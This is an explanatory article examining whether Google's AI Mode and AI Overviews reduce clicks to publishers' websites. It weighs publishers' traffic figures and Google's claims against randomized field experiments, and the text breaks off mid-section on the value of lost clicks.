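# Google's AI Mode: does it send fewer clicks to websites and serve users worse?

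## How AI Mode answers a search, and how clicks are counted

AI Mode is a Google search page that replaces the usual list of links with a written AI answer, links to sources and a box for follow-up questions. On 21 September 2026, *Research Shows Google AI Mode Sends Less Clicks* (Montti, 2026) reported in the trade publication Search Engine Journal on a study of more than 1,000 users in which Google sent websites fewer clicks and people disliked the result. The findings match those of a paper that Stephanie T. Wang, Jeffrey Gleason, Yakov Bart, Christo Wilson and Danaé Metaxa released on 18 August, *AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals Without Improving User Experience*. In a field experiment, Wang and colleagues randomly assigned 1,100 people to different versions of Google Search and recorded their everyday browsing. They registered their plan beforehand, which makes it harder to pick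 an analysis to suit the results. *Examining New Research, "AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals"* (Lazuk, 2026) gives the main result, a drop of 18.8 percentage points in the share of searches that led to an outside website when people had only AI Mode.

Reading that figure takes some knowledge of what AI Mode does with a question, and of what people are counting when they count clicks.

### One question on three pages

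Google's guide for website owners uses the example of someone who types "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds". Suppose first that the results page contains only links. Google's software has already visited a vast number of web pages and stored them in an index. It finds the stored pages that suit the query, ranks them, and lists their titles, each with a line or two of extract. The searcher clicks on a gardening site because the extract is too short to explain how to fix the lawn. Well before generative AI, Google had begun to answer some queries on the results page itself. It put a passage from a web page in a box at the top, so a searcher who only wanted the boiling point of water didn't need to click.

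Standard Search, Google's ordinary results page today, may put an AI Overview at the top. This is a short summary of how to deal with weeds, written by a version of Gemini, Google's AI model, with links to pages that support it. According to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), the summary appears above all other results and sometimes above Google's own adverts. The gardening site is still on the page, but the searcher sees the summary first. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) says that an overview appears only when it adds something to what Search already offers and Google's systems have high confidence in its quality. Breaking news may therefore get no overview, and Google tries not to show one for unusual queries on which the web has little good material.

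AI Mode replaces the list of links with a full written answer, which includes links for further reading. Searchers can reach it from a tab on the results page, from the Google app, at its own web address, or by choosing to "dive deeper" from an AI Overview. It uses earlier questions as context, so someone who has just read about herbicides for a lawn can ask whether they are safe for a dog without mentioning the lawn again.

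### From the question to the answer

AI Mode first splits the question into subtopics and searches for all of them at the same time, which Google calls query fan-out. For the weedy lawn, Google's examples of the extra searches are "best herbicides for lawns", "remove weeds without chemicals" and one on prevention. Robby Stein of Google gave another example in an interview covered by Search Engine Journal. When someone asks for things to do in Nashville with a group, he said, the model generates questions about restaurants, bars and activities for children, and "it'll start Googling basically".

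These extra searches use the same index and ranking systems as ordinary Search. Google's systems fetch pages that rank well and extract the relevant information, which the model uses to write its answer. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, lets the model use fetched documents as well as patterns it learned in training. AI Mode also draws on Google's own data, including the Knowledge Graph (a database of facts) and shopping listings for billions of products.

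The model also partly determines where links appear. Google said it trained the model to predict when a link would be useful, such as when the user will probably want to book tickets. The model can find more supporting pages while it writes the answer. AI Mode and AI Overviews will probably show different links for the same query because they use different models and techniques. Google has since added link previews. *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* illustrates them with a question about where to renew a passport, in which a pop-up shows the State Department's page before the user clicks.

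Fan-out can both help and hurt a publisher, which here means any outside website that Google links to, such as a newspaper, Wikipedia or Reddit. A gardening site with a good page on chemical-free weeding can appear in the answer to a broad question for which it would never have ranked. But a searcher who would once have run three searches and looked at three pages of links now runs one search. Google advertises AI Mode for questions that used to take several searches.

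When Google's systems have too little confidence in an AI answer, AI Mode shows a set of web links instead. In 2025 Google expected this to happen mostly for current events. Otherwise, AI Mode answers far more queries than AI Overviews do, and harder ones. Google warns that AI Mode can misinterpret a web page or miss the context, and advises users to click the source links and check anything important.

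Google introduced AI Overviews in 2024 and said by March 2025 that they had more than a billion users. That month it began testing AI Mode with paying subscribers who had opted in. The official American launch came in May 2025 at Google I/O, the company's developer conference, after three months of testing by the count of Aleyda Solis' *Google AI Mode's Query Fan-Out Technique*. In mid-July, Tech Brew (2025) still described the national roll-out as having happened in recent weeks. AI Mode then launched in Britain, and Google now lists it as available in more than 200 countries and territories, though not in France. The underlying model has also changed from a version of Gemini 2.0 to a version of 2.5, and Google later added Gemini 3 Pro as an option. Measurements of AI Mode therefore depend on when they were taken, and data from before May 2025 are of almost no use for studying how the American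 public uses it.

### Why both sides need the click

Most publishers earn money from visits to their sites, either by showing adverts or by persuading a small share of visitors to subscribe. A gardener who gets the weeding advice on Google's page and stays there doesn't see the site's adverts or its subscription offer. Publishers call the visits that Google sends "referral traffic", and some have built whole businesses on it.

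UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* describes publishers hurt by falling search traffic. Business Insider's traffic from unpaid search results fell 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and the company cut 21% of its staff. Vox Media began selling parts of its business in May 2026, citing the "decimation of search traffic". These cases show how heavily publishers depend on search, but they are much weaker evidence about the effect of AI. The Business Insider figure starts two years before AI Overviews existed and ends a month before AI Mode opened to the American public, so something else must have caused part of the fall, and AI Mode caused hardly any of it.

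Google also needs publishers. Without gardening sites in the index, AI Mode would have little to retrieve about lawns and would have to rely on the model's training. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, from June 2026, describes websites as helping to "ground" its AI responses. It also announces a test of a switch in Search Console, Google's free tool for site owners, that lets a site opt out of AI features. A site that opts out gets no links or visits from those features, though Google promises not to lower its ranking elsewhere in Search.

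Google's guide for publishers also advises them to write first-hand accounts, such as why one buyer waived the inspection and what the sewer line looked like, rather than "commodity" articles, such as seven tips for first-time homebuyers. First-hand work usually costs more to produce. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026), a study of how ChatGPT's search feature affects households' browsing, raises the longer-run question of what producers will earn from the information that AI search uses. It also notes that a website can rank high among the sites ChatGPT sends people to and still lose visits overall, if it loses more visits from conventional search than it gains from ChatGPT.

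### Counting the clicks

Suppose 100 people put the lawn question to Standard Search and 50 of them click through to an outside website. Wang and colleagues define the click-through rate as the share of all searches that lead to a click on an outside site, so the rate here is 50%. If 100 similar people ask the same question in AI Mode and 40 click, the rate has fallen by 10 percentage points, or by 20 percent, since 10 is a fifth of 50. The experiment's 18.8 figure is in percentage points, so the share of clicks it represents depends on the rate in the comparison group.

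The remaining searches, 50 in Standard Search and 60 in AI Mode, are zero-click searches. UCLA Anderson Review cites an estimate by the research firm SparkToro that as many as 68% of American Google searches in the first four months of 2026 ended without a click through to a publicly available website. Such figures depend on which clicks researchers count. A searcher who leaves the lawn results for a YouTube video has clicked, but on a site Google owns. One who clicks an advert has gone to an outside site, but that site paid for the visit. Researchers treat these cases differently, so it is risky to compare zero-click figures without checking how each was counted.

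A zero-click search can still be successful. If the gardener left because the page had already explained what to do, researchers call it "good abandonment". The search counts as zero-click whether the gardener left for that reason or gave up in irritation.

Pew Research Center used the browsing records of 900 American adults from March 2025 to count clicks on the sources cited inside an AI summary separately from clicks on the other results. People very rarely clicked on the cited sources. These records are from before AI Mode's American launch, so the finding is about AI Overviews.

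Site owners use "click-through rate" to mean something different again, which causes a lot of confusion. In Search Console, it is clicks divided by impressions, where an impression is one showing of a link to the site. To illustrate the difference with the earlier example of 100 searches, we can assume that Standard Search shows ten links each time, AI Mode shows five, and nobody clicks more than once.

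| | Standard Search | AI Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | 100 | 100 |
| Searches with a click to an outside site | 50 | 40 |
| Click-through rate per search | 50% | 40% |
| Links shown | 1,000 | 500 |
| Click-through rate per link shown | 5% | 8% |

Publishers as a group have lost ten visits, and their click-through rate as Search Console measures it has gone up by more than half.

Site owners had no separate figures for Google's AI features until June 2026, when Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) announced a report that covered only impressions. Google added clicks in December. On 1 December it also announced that 50% of the sites with daily impressions in its AI features get a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall (quoted in Schwartz, *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data*, 2026).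 This can be true even if AI answers reduce visits to the same sites. The statistic compares clicks per link shown, and the overall figure includes the AI features. Neither rate measures how many searchers would have clicked if there had been no AI answer.

Early click-through rates from site owners vary widely. Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad*, looked at ten sites and found rates in the AI features from 0.09% to 4.74%. Together the sites had about 250,000 clicks on 165 million impressions, or 0.15%, but one site supplied 92.8% of the impressions, so the average mostly reflects that site. On Schwartz's own site, the AI features had a higher rate than Search as a whole, 0.7% against 0.4%. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*, checked another set of sites and found that most of them did not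 fit Google's claim, but acknowledged that they were not a representative sample of the web. Wilson-Beales also notes the most important limitation, which is that the reports cannot show how much traffic AI has displaced.

Google's other favoured measure is total clicks. Its *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, from August 2025, described Google's total organic click volume, meaning clicks on unpaid results, as "relatively stable" from one year to the next. This total is roughly the click rate per search multiplied by the number of searches. If AI Mode's 40% applied to 125 searches instead of 100, publishers would still get 50 clicks. The total can therefore hold steady while the rate falls, provided that people search more.

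Searches are hard to count in AI Mode. When one question replaces three old searches, the click-through rate per search understates what publishers lose. The rate can also overstate the loss if a researcher counts each follow-up question as a search. For example, a gardener who asks four questions about the same lawn and then clicks once has a click-through rate of 25%, but it would be 100% if the four questions counted as one search.

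## What publishers say and what Google says

Publishers mostly quote the visits their own sites have lost, while Google mostly quotes the total number of clicks it sends to the whole web. Both sets of figures can be right. Publishers see an AI answer as a substitute for the pages it draws on, because people read the answer instead. Google sees it as a complement that leads people to pages they would not otherwise have opened.

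### The publishers' case

Publishers describe a bargain with Google in which they let it copy their pages into its index and it sends them readers. In their view, Google now breaks that bargain by using the copies to write AI answers, which it shows first. Penske Media, a publisher suing Google, told an American federal court in February 2026 that Google had "shattered the longstanding bargain", according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Adds More AI Search Links, Still No Click Data For SEOs*.

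If publishers are right, better AI answers hurt them, because a fuller answer gives readers less reason to open the source. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, predicted in June 2025 that people would be "reading the summaries of your content, not the original content". Engadget's *Google: Actually, AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* also reports his claim that a decade earlier Google sent a publisher one visitor for every two pages it copied, and that the ratio of visitors to pages had since dropped.

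Axios' *The digital world disruption* (2026) goes further, saying that Google has "basically stopped sending people to websites", including Axios' own. That is an exaggeration, since the same article reports that Google Search traffic to publishers fell 34% over a year. A loss of that size can still put a business that depends on advertising out of business.

### What publishers have measured

The 34% comes from Chartbeat, whose software measures audiences for thousands of sites. Chartbeat also supplied data on more than 2,500 news sites for a report by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford. Those sites' traffic from Google Search fell 33% between November 2024 and November 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%*. The 40% in that title is a forecast from the institute's survey of 280 media leaders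 in 51 countries, who expected search referrals to fall by a further 43% over three years.

Small publishers have lost the largest share of their search traffic. Chartbeat data in Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) show that search referrals fell over two years by 60% for publishers with 1,000 to 10,000 page views a day, 47% for medium-sized ones and 22% for large ones. Visits from ChatGPT tripled in a year but remained below 1% of traffic, too few to make up the difference, according to Search Engine Land's *Small publisher search traffic fell 60% over two years*.

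Trade bodies report smaller average falls. Digital Content Next, whose members include the New York Times and Condé Nast, collected figures from 19 of its roughly 40 member companies over eight weeks in May and June 2025. Google referrals fell by a median of 10% from a year earlier, with news brands down 7% and other brands down 14%. The 25% in the headline of Digiday's *Google AI Overviews linked to 25% drop in publisher referral traffic* is from the upper end of the range of declines.

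Digiday also describes evidence that Britain's Professional Publishers Association sent to the competition regulator. One lifestyle publisher still ranked on the first page for "how to get rid of" a certain insect, and Google showed its link about as often as before, but its click-through rate fell from 5.1% to 0.6% in a year. A motoring publisher lost 25% of the traffic to its articles that ranked first, even though its visibility in search rose by 7%. These cases are more informative than most because lower rankings alone don't explain the losses.

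DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, reported the largest fall in click-through rates, up to 89%. That was the worst result for certain queries with AI Overviews, not DMG's total loss of traffic. The Mail's website gave more useful figures in May 2025, when it reported a usual click-through rate of 13% on desktop computers and 20% on phones, but 5% and 7% when an AI Overview appeared. AdExchanger's *The AI Search Reckoning Is Dismantling Open Web Traffic* collects this and other cases, including HuffPost, which lost half its search referrals between April 2022 and April 2025, and the music blog Stereogum, which lost 70% of its advertising revenue in 2025.

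### Why a fall in traffic does not show its cause

Some of these losses began too early for AI answers to explain them fully. HuffPost's figures, like Business Insider's, start two years before Google launched AI Overviews. Charleston Crafted, a home improvement blog that AdExchanger lists among the affected sites, lost 70% of its traffic between March and May 2024. AI Overviews didn't launch in the United States until that May, so they cannot account for much of the drop.

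Other changes may also have reduced publishers' traffic. Stereogum's founder blamed AI Overviews most, but also blamed Facebook and X for making links less prominent. Publishers can also lose Google visits when people ask a chatbot instead. Nicolas Padilla, H. Tai Lam, Anja Lambrecht and Brett Hollenbeck compared 2,041 Americans who took up ChatGPT or a rival in its first year with people who had not yet done so. UCLA Anderson Review reports that the adopters' use of conventional search engines did not change for about five months, then fell by 21.7%.

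Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, found that click-through rates on unpaid results fell 41% in a year even for queries with no AI Overview. UCLA Anderson Review says the cause is unclear. If rates were falling that fast without an overview, comparing rates before and after a query gained one will overstate the overview's effect.

The Mail avoided that problem by comparing queries with and without overviews in the same month. But Google tends to show overviews for questions that a short summary can answer, and people may have clicked on fewer results for those questions even before overviews existed.

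None of this rules out Google's AI answers as a cause of the decline. Traffic fell by a third across 2,500 news sites in one year, which is too broad a fall to be bad luck at a few of them, and the insect query looks very much like substitution. But the traffic figures don't show how many visits a publisher would have had without AI answers. They are even less informative about AI Mode, because nearly all of them cover either AI Overviews or Google Search as a whole.

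### Google's case, claim by claim

Google's fullest response is a blog post that Liz Reid, its head of Search, published on 6 August 2025. "It's not the web or AI — it's both," she wrote, arguing that an AI answer gives people an overview, after which they click to learn more or buy something. A gardener who asks about weeds, for example, might learn that acid soil could be the problem, and then visit a site about soil testing that a search for weedkiller would not have turned up. Nick Fox, the Google executive above Reid, said in a 2025 podcast that a paragraph or two is unlikely to replace a full, well-researched article, and that it is "kind of reductionist" to claim that AI replaces the web (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google Questions AI Overview Click Studies & Says Web Is Thriving*, 2025).

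Reid first claimed that total clicks were "relatively stable". The post gave no total and no breakdown by country or type of site. It also left unclear whether the count includes clicks to Google's own YouTube or visits by automated programs. But Similarweb, a web traffic analytics firm, estimated that worldwide search traffic by humans fell about 15% in the year to June 2025, according to 9to5Google. Google told The Economist that it had seen no "dramatic decline" but would not share data.

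Even if the total was stable, that is weak evidence about AI Mode, because the feature had been open to the American public for less than three months when Reid wrote. AI Overviews had already launched by the summer of 2024, so the earlier year in the comparison also included AI answers.

Her second claim was that people were searching more and asking longer, more complex questions. This has some outside support. UCLA Anderson Review cites browsing data from the research firm Datos in which queries of six to nine words grew fastest. Alphabet, Google's parent company, later said queries reached a record in the first quarter of 2026. Google's argument depends on this extra searching, but Reid did not say how much there was or how often it led to a click.

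Reid also wrote that people saw more links on a page with an AI Overview than on the old results page, which gave websites more chances to get a click. She gave no count, and more links do not necessarily mean more visits. The claim also does not apply to AI Mode, which drops the usual list of links.

Reid's fourth claim was that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks" than a year earlier, meaning clicks where the user doesn't quickly click back. This could be true even if websites were getting fewer visits overall. Suppose Google sent 100 clicks one year, 70 of them quality clicks, and 97 the next, 71 of them quality clicks. The total would still be "relatively stable", as the first claim said, but websites would have lost three visits. Google published neither the total nor the number of quality clicks. When reporters asked in May 2025 for data behind an earlier version of the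 claim, a representative said the company had "no data to share".

In October 2025 Reid told the Wall Street Journal that some of the clicks AI Overviews replaced were "bounce clicks", from people who opened a page and went straight back to Google. Her August post had also accepted that someone who asks when the next full moon is may not click at all. Google therefore concedes that AI Overviews replace some visits, but argues that most of the lost visits had little value and that new searches make up for them.

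Reid also wrote that Google's data showed people were happier with Search. She did not say how Google measured this, or whether it compared people who had AI answers with people who did not.

Reid also wrote in the post that users were moving towards forums, videos, podcasts and first-hand accounts, so some sites were gaining traffic and others losing it while the total held up. This may well be true, and it would explain much of the difference between the two sides' numbers. But Google didn't say which sites had gained or lost, and more visits to forums don't help a news site that has lost a third of its search visits.

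### Google's objections to outside studies

Reid dismissed reports of dramatic declines as based on "flawed methodologies, isolated examples", or changes that came before Google's AI features. The timing objection is a good one against HuffPost and Charleston Crafted, and the insect query is an isolated example. But none of the three objections refutes Chartbeat's later figures, which cover thousands of sites over a year that began after AI Overviews launched. Google also called Pew's methods flawed when Pew found that people clicked less on results pages with an AI summary.

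Fox's evidence in 2025 that "the web is thriving" was a 45% increase in the amount of content on it. That figure reflects how much people, and increasingly machines, are publishing, but it doesn't measure how many visitors publishers get.

### What Google has said in 2026

On 17 July 2026 Fox said that AI features in Search were sending "billions of clicks to websites every week". Google had earlier claimed that Search as a whole sends billions a day. Search Engine Journal's *Google Puts A Number On AI Search Clicks, Without The Data* (2026) points out that Google published no baseline or method for either figure. PPC Land's *Google touts billions of weekly AI search clicks* quotes a reply to Fox that called his figure "a vanity metric without a denominator".

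The complaint is fair. If "billions" can mean anything from two to nine billion, AI features could supply anywhere from 3% of Google's clicks (two billion out of 63 billion a week) to 64% (nine billion out of 14 billion).

Google's latest statement, *Build your audience and measure performance with new Search updates* (Loew, 2026), accompanied the December release of click figures in Search Console. Google had a legal reason to publish them. The *Publisher conduct requirement* (2026), which Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had already imposed, requires Google to give publishers impressions, clicks and click-through rates for these features.

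The new reports combine AI Mode with AI Overviews, so a publisher cannot tell what AI Mode alone sends. They also group searches into topics instead of listing them. According to Schwartz, Google says that many of the queries are unique and that showing them would breach users' privacy.

Early checks of the reports have not decisively favoured either side. Southern (2026), in *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR*, compared ten sites and found that their combined click-through rate from AI features was less than half that from web search. Schwartz polled search marketers, and more saw a lower rate from AI features than a higher one, but not by a wide margin. Wilson-Beales found that impressions in AI features had risen on every site in his set, while click-through rates had fallen on most.

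Google does not appear to have replied publicly to either of the two field experiments that bear directly on the dispute. Wang and colleagues tested AI Mode, and Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen tested AI Overviews in a study that came out in April 2026. Both experiments assigned people at random, so Google's complaints about timing and isolated examples would not apply to them.

### "It depends on the query"

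Some search marketers think both sides generalise too much. Frank Olivo, who runs a marketing firm for healthcare providers, argues this in *Google AI Mode sends traffic on 69% of transactional queries*, a Search Engine Land article that also reports his own small study. In his example, an AI answer can tell someone what a basal cell carcinoma looks like, but a person who needs a dermatologist to look at a mole will want to read reviews and compare clinics, probably on several websites. Schwartz similarly says that clicks depend on the query, the content and whether the AI response leaves a reason to click.

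This is the most plausible of the three positions as a description of how people behave, and Reid's full-moon example shows that Google accepts part of it. Publishers can take little comfort from it, though. Olivo, who is writing for clinics and other local businesses, tells anyone who relies on "how-to" traffic to worry. Newspapers, recipe blogs and gardening sites depend largely on questions that an AI answer can at least partly satisfy.

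Google has also extended AI Overviews to more commercial searches and to searches for particular websites. Informational searches fell from 91% of those that triggered an overview in January 2025 to 57% by October, according to the search data company Semrush. Google's choice of which queries suit a summary matters less in AI Mode, which answers most queries.

Publishers and Google are left with five disagreements:

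1. Does AI Mode itself cause people to click less? Publishers blame AI answers for their losses, while Google points to stable totals and changing tastes.
2. Were the lost clicks worth anything? Google says many were bounces, but publishers say they were readers.
3. Are users better served? Google says people are happier and search more, without having published the evidence.
4. How much traffic is at stake in ordinary use, when people can choose between AI Mode and Standard Search and ask very different kinds of question?
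5. Should regulators act? Publishers want more control over their pages and payment for their use, while Google says its exchange with the web remains strong.

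## What the experiment did to people's searches, and what happened to clicks

Wang and colleagues tested whether AI answers reduce clicks to websites by changing the search page while people searched as usual. They randomly assigned 1,100 Google users to three groups. The first kept Standard Search, with AI Overviews wherever Google chose to show them. The second had Google without AI Overviews or AI Mode, and the third had only AI Mode. *Studie* (Dobler, 2026), a German article on the experiment, leads with the third group's week in AI Mode.

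Outside researchers can alter Google's pages with a browser extension, a small program that runs inside the browser. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) describes a similar experiment. For one group, the extension deleted AI Overviews as they appeared and moved the other results up, and for a separate group it sent searches straight to AI Mode.

### Why random assignment matters here

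Most earlier data on AI answers and clicks came from comparing different searches. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) used a month of browsing records from 900 Americans. They clicked a result on 8% of pages with an AI Overview and 15% of pages without one. The paper does not claim that overviews caused the difference. As with the Mail's figures, Google may have shown overviews mostly on searches that would have led to few clicks anyway.

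Randomisation should make such searches about equally common in every arm at the start of the experiment. The other explanations that publishers and Google argue over should also affect all three arms about equally. If Google changes its rankings, or people start to prefer podcasts to articles, clicks may fall in every arm, but these changes are unlikely to cause a large difference between arms.

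Chance can still produce a small gap between arms. Three equal arms would have about 370 people each. If people's click-through rates typically differed from the average by 25 percentage points, a rough calculation suggests that chance alone would usually move the difference between two arms by about two points. The gaps Wang and colleagues found are several times larger.

### What happened to clicks

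The share of searches that led to a click on an outside website was 18.8 percentage points lower when people had only AI Mode than when they had Standard Search. Removing the AI features from Standard Search raised the share by 8.8 points. Both figures come from Lazuk's summary of the paper.

People clicked most when they had no AI answers, less when they had some, and least when AI Mode handled every search. This order alone is strong evidence against Google's argument that AI answers mainly complement websites. If they did, the order should have been the reverse.

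The effect of the 18.8-point drop on publishers depends on how often people clicked to begin with. If 60% of searches in Standard Search led to a click on an outside site, AI Mode reduced such searches by 31%. If the starting rate was 40%, it reduced them by 47%. Either would be a serious loss for a site that depends on advertising.

Much of the difference between the effects of AI Mode and AI Overviews on clicks may come from how often each one appears, rather than how much each answer discourages clicking. Agarwal and Sen found overviews on about 42% of their participants' searches in early 2026. If the share was similar for Wang and colleagues, and removing the AI features made no difference to the other 58%, the 8.8-point gain across all searches would have been a gain of about 21 points on the searches with overviews.

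AI Mode answers nearly every search, and the gap between it and a Google with no AI features is 27.6 points (18.8 plus 8.8). On these assumptions, an AI Mode answer reduces clicks to websites somewhat more than an overview does, by 27.6 points compared with 21. The comparison is rough because Google chooses which searches get an overview, and those may be the ones where a summary is most likely to replace a click. Still, it suggests that publishers should worry about Google showing more overviews as well as about AI Mode.

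### News, Reddit and Wikipedia

AI Mode reduced clicks to news sites, Reddit and Wikipedia. The loss for Wikipedia is the least surprising, because many people go there for a fact or short explanation that an AI answer can supply.

Reddit also lost clicks when people had only AI Mode. This loss is harder for Google to explain, because Reid had attributed publishers' losses partly to a shift in taste towards forums, and Reddit is one of the largest forums. A change in taste can't explain the loss, because people in the other arms were just as likely to have come to like forums.

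Google had expected AI Mode to fall back to plain web links mostly for current events, but it did not do so often enough to prevent news sites from losing clicks. Many searches that lead to a news site are not about breaking news. Someone who wants to know how a mortgage rate works may previously have read a newspaper's explainer, and AI Mode can write such an explainer itself.

### Did people search more?

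The experiment also allows a check on whether AI Mode leads people to search more, as Google's defence of its click totals requires.

If half of all searches in Standard Search led to an outside site, 100 searches would produce 50 visits. With AI Mode, the rate would fall to 31.2%, so people would have to make about 160 searches, or 60% more, to produce the same 50 visits.

According to Lazuk, people in the AI Mode arm had fewer search sessions (runs of searches made close together) and did not make more searches in each one. Their total number of Google searches therefore probably fell. If it fell by 10% in the example, 90 searches would produce only 28 visits. Websites would then lose more visits than the drop in the click-through rate alone would cause.

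The experiment could have missed a small increase in searches per session. But for Google's argument to hold, the increase would have to be large enough to offset the drop in sessions, and an increase that large would be much harder to miss.

The result also rules out the possibility that the click-through rate fell only because each follow-up question counted as a search. If that were the reason, the number of searches per session should have gone up, and it did not.

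People spent longer on each session while clicks went down. Lazuk reasonably takes this as a sign that AI search keeps more attention inside Google, but the extra time doesn't prove that people got more out of the page. A gardener might spend it reading a thorough answer about weeds, or hunting for a link to a particular garden centre.

Data from people who chose to use AI Mode also don't support the idea that it leads to longer strings of searches. Search Engine Journal reports that the search data company Semrush found an average of two to three queries in an AI Mode session, against about five in traditional search. Those people may have brought different questions to AI Mode, so the comparison is weak evidence that AI Mode caused the difference. One AI answer may also have replaced several searches.

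#### Longer questions

Google also says that AI leads people to ask longer and more complex questions. Wang and colleagues found no increase in queries phrased as questions among people who had only AI Mode, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI Mode itself quickly changes how people search.

This result is consistent with the browsing data in which longer queries grew fastest. People who already want to ask a long question may choose AI Mode because it suits them, while people assigned to it at random may keep typing searches like "weather" and "garden centre opening times". Habits may also take longer than a week to change, since many people have spent twenty years typing two or three keywords into Google.

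#### A case where AI answers did lead to more searching

AI answers can increase searching in other settings. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) describes an experiment in which a publisher's search page gave some readers an AI answer with cited articles. Those readers made follow-up searches more often and opened more of the cited articles, but they opened fewer articles from the ordinary results and browsed less elsewhere on the site.

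So the behaviour Google describes is real, at least in one setting. But every article in that experiment belonged to the publisher running the search page, so the publisher benefited from the extra searches. When someone asks Google a follow-up question, Google gets another search, but a website gets nothing unless the person clicks through to it. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* warns that more searching may increase use of a search service without bringing publishers more readers.

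### Dropouts and workarounds

Random assignment makes the groups comparable on the first day. They stay comparable only if people remain in the experiment and use the version of Google they were assigned. AI Mode puts this at risk because it changes the page so much that some people will want the usual links back.

Agarwal and Sen ran into this problem too. They had expected many people to leave their AI Mode group, and expected those people to differ from the ones who left the other groups. Many did leave, and many participants installed other extensions to get around the redirection, so Agarwal and Sen treat their AI Mode results as exploratory. Among the people who kept to AI Mode, click-through rates to publishers were substantially lower than in the control group. Wang and colleagues' result points in the same direction, but the agreement isn't conclusive because dropouts could have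 biased both results in that direction.

The direction of the bias depends on what unhappy participants do. If they leave the study, the measured fall in clicks may be too large, because people who like visiting websites have the most reason to leave the AI Mode group, and those who remain would have clicked less on any version of Google. If they stay in the study but secretly switch back to Standard Search, the measured fall will be too small, because their clicks there count toward the AI Mode group.

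A worked example shows roughly how bad the first problem would have to be. Suppose the average click-through rate is 50%, AI Mode has no effect, and everyone who leaves the AI Mode group has a rate of 80%. If a fifth of the group leaves, the average among the rest is 42.5%, an apparent fall of 7.5 points. To produce the full 18.8 points, nearly two fifths of the group would have to leave, all with that 80% rate, while the Standard Search arm lost nobody. Dropouts could plausibly exaggerate the effect of AI Mode, but it is much harder to see how they could have created all of it.

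Users in the arm without AI features had little reason to drop out, because their page looked like an ordinary Google page with one box missing. Agarwal and Sen's participants generally did not work out what the experiment had changed. Dropouts are therefore less likely to have distorted the 8.8-point rise in this arm than the 18.8-point fall. Both results suggest that people visit more websites when Google doesn't answer their questions itself.

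On the first disagreement, publishers are right that AI answers cause people to click less. AI Mode very likely causes a larger fall in clicks than Standard Search with its overviews, but reporting the size of that fall to a decimal place overstates how precisely it is known.

### Searches that moved elsewhere

People can also stay in the experiment but do some of their searches outside Google. AI Mode increased the use of rival search engines by 11.2 percentage points, which could lower Google's click-through rate even if nobody became less willing to click.

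Suppose a person makes 100 searches on Google. Of these, 30 are attempts to reach a particular website, such as a bank's, and all 30 end in a click. The other 70 are questions, of which 20 lead to a click, so the overall click rate is 50%. The person finds AI Mode a nuisance for reaching websites and does 15 of those 30 searches on Bing instead. Google is left with 85 searches and 35 clicks, so its click rate falls to 41%, even though the person visits just as many websites as before.

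This probably explains only a small part of the result. If the 11.2 points refer to people, an extra one in nine people used a rival engine. Even if all of them behaved as in the example, the arm's average would fall by only about one point. The moved searches matter more for total visits, because a website that loses a visit from Google may get it back from Bing.

### A week, and which device

A week is too short to show how people adapt to AI Mode, though it is long enough to see whether they click. New users may overlook the source links at first and use them more later. They are at least as likely to come to trust the answers and check fewer sources, or to start asking the long questions Google has in mind. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities, which would move the figure in opposite directions.

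Phones are another source of uncertainty for experiments that use browser extensions. Agarwal and Sen's extension worked only in Chrome on desktop computers, so it missed the searches their participants made on phones. Results could differ there because an AI answer can push everything else off the smaller screen.

The Daily Mail's figures for AI Overviews suggest that a desktop result could understate the percentage-point fall in click-through rate on phones. When an overview appeared, the newspaper's click-through rate was 8 points lower on desktop computers and 13 points lower on phones, though the proportional falls were almost the same, at 62% and 65%. These figures cover one newspaper and did not come from random assignment, but nothing in them suggests that the effect disappears on phones.

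## Whether the lost clicks had value

Google's main defence is that the clicks it no longer sends had little value. Reid repeated the argument on Bloomberg's *Odd Lots* podcast in April 2026. Search Engine Journal's *Google Pushes "Bounce Clicks" Explanation For AI Overview Traffic Loss* points out that she has never published data to support it.

Outsiders can test the claim without Google's data. If AI Overviews mostly remove shallow visits, hiding the overviews should bring those visits back and make the average visit look worse. Agarwal and Sen ran this test in their field experiment. It is the best evidence so far on the value of the lost clicks, though it is much stronger for AI Overviews than for AI Mode.

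### Who took part

Agarwal and Sen recruited Americans through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They wanted people who used Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser, and who did more on their computers than fill in surveys. Of the 3,710 people who started the screening survey, 1,065 entered the experiment. According to PPC Land, Agarwal and Sen excluded 19 people who worked as search-quality raters for Google, because their searches were unlikely to resemble other people's.

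The browser extension checked each person's previous 20 days of browsing to make sure they were active enough. Each person then had a 36% chance of keeping Standard Search (396 people), a 36% chance of having AI Overviews hidden (374 people) and a 28% chance of going to AI Mode for every search (295 people). For two weeks each, between 7 January and 10 February 2026, the extension recorded people's searches, clicks and time spent on the pages they opened. In the Standard Search and hidden AI Overviews groups, more than 95% of people either noticed no change to Google or weren't sure.

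Agarwal and Sen registered their plan, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026), the day before the experiment began. Its main outcomes included clicks and time on the clicked page, with bounce rates and a survey as secondary outcomes. They therefore committed to measuring the quality of clicks before they could know which side the results would favour. They planned for about 1,500 participants and fell well short, but their pilots suggested that 125 people per arm would be enough to detect a five-point change in clicks on searches with overviews.

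### How many clicks disappeared

In the April draft, searches that triggered an overview averaged 0.61 clicks on unpaid outside links when the extension hid the overview, and 0.38 when people saw it. Overviews therefore cut clicks by 0.23 per search, or 38%.

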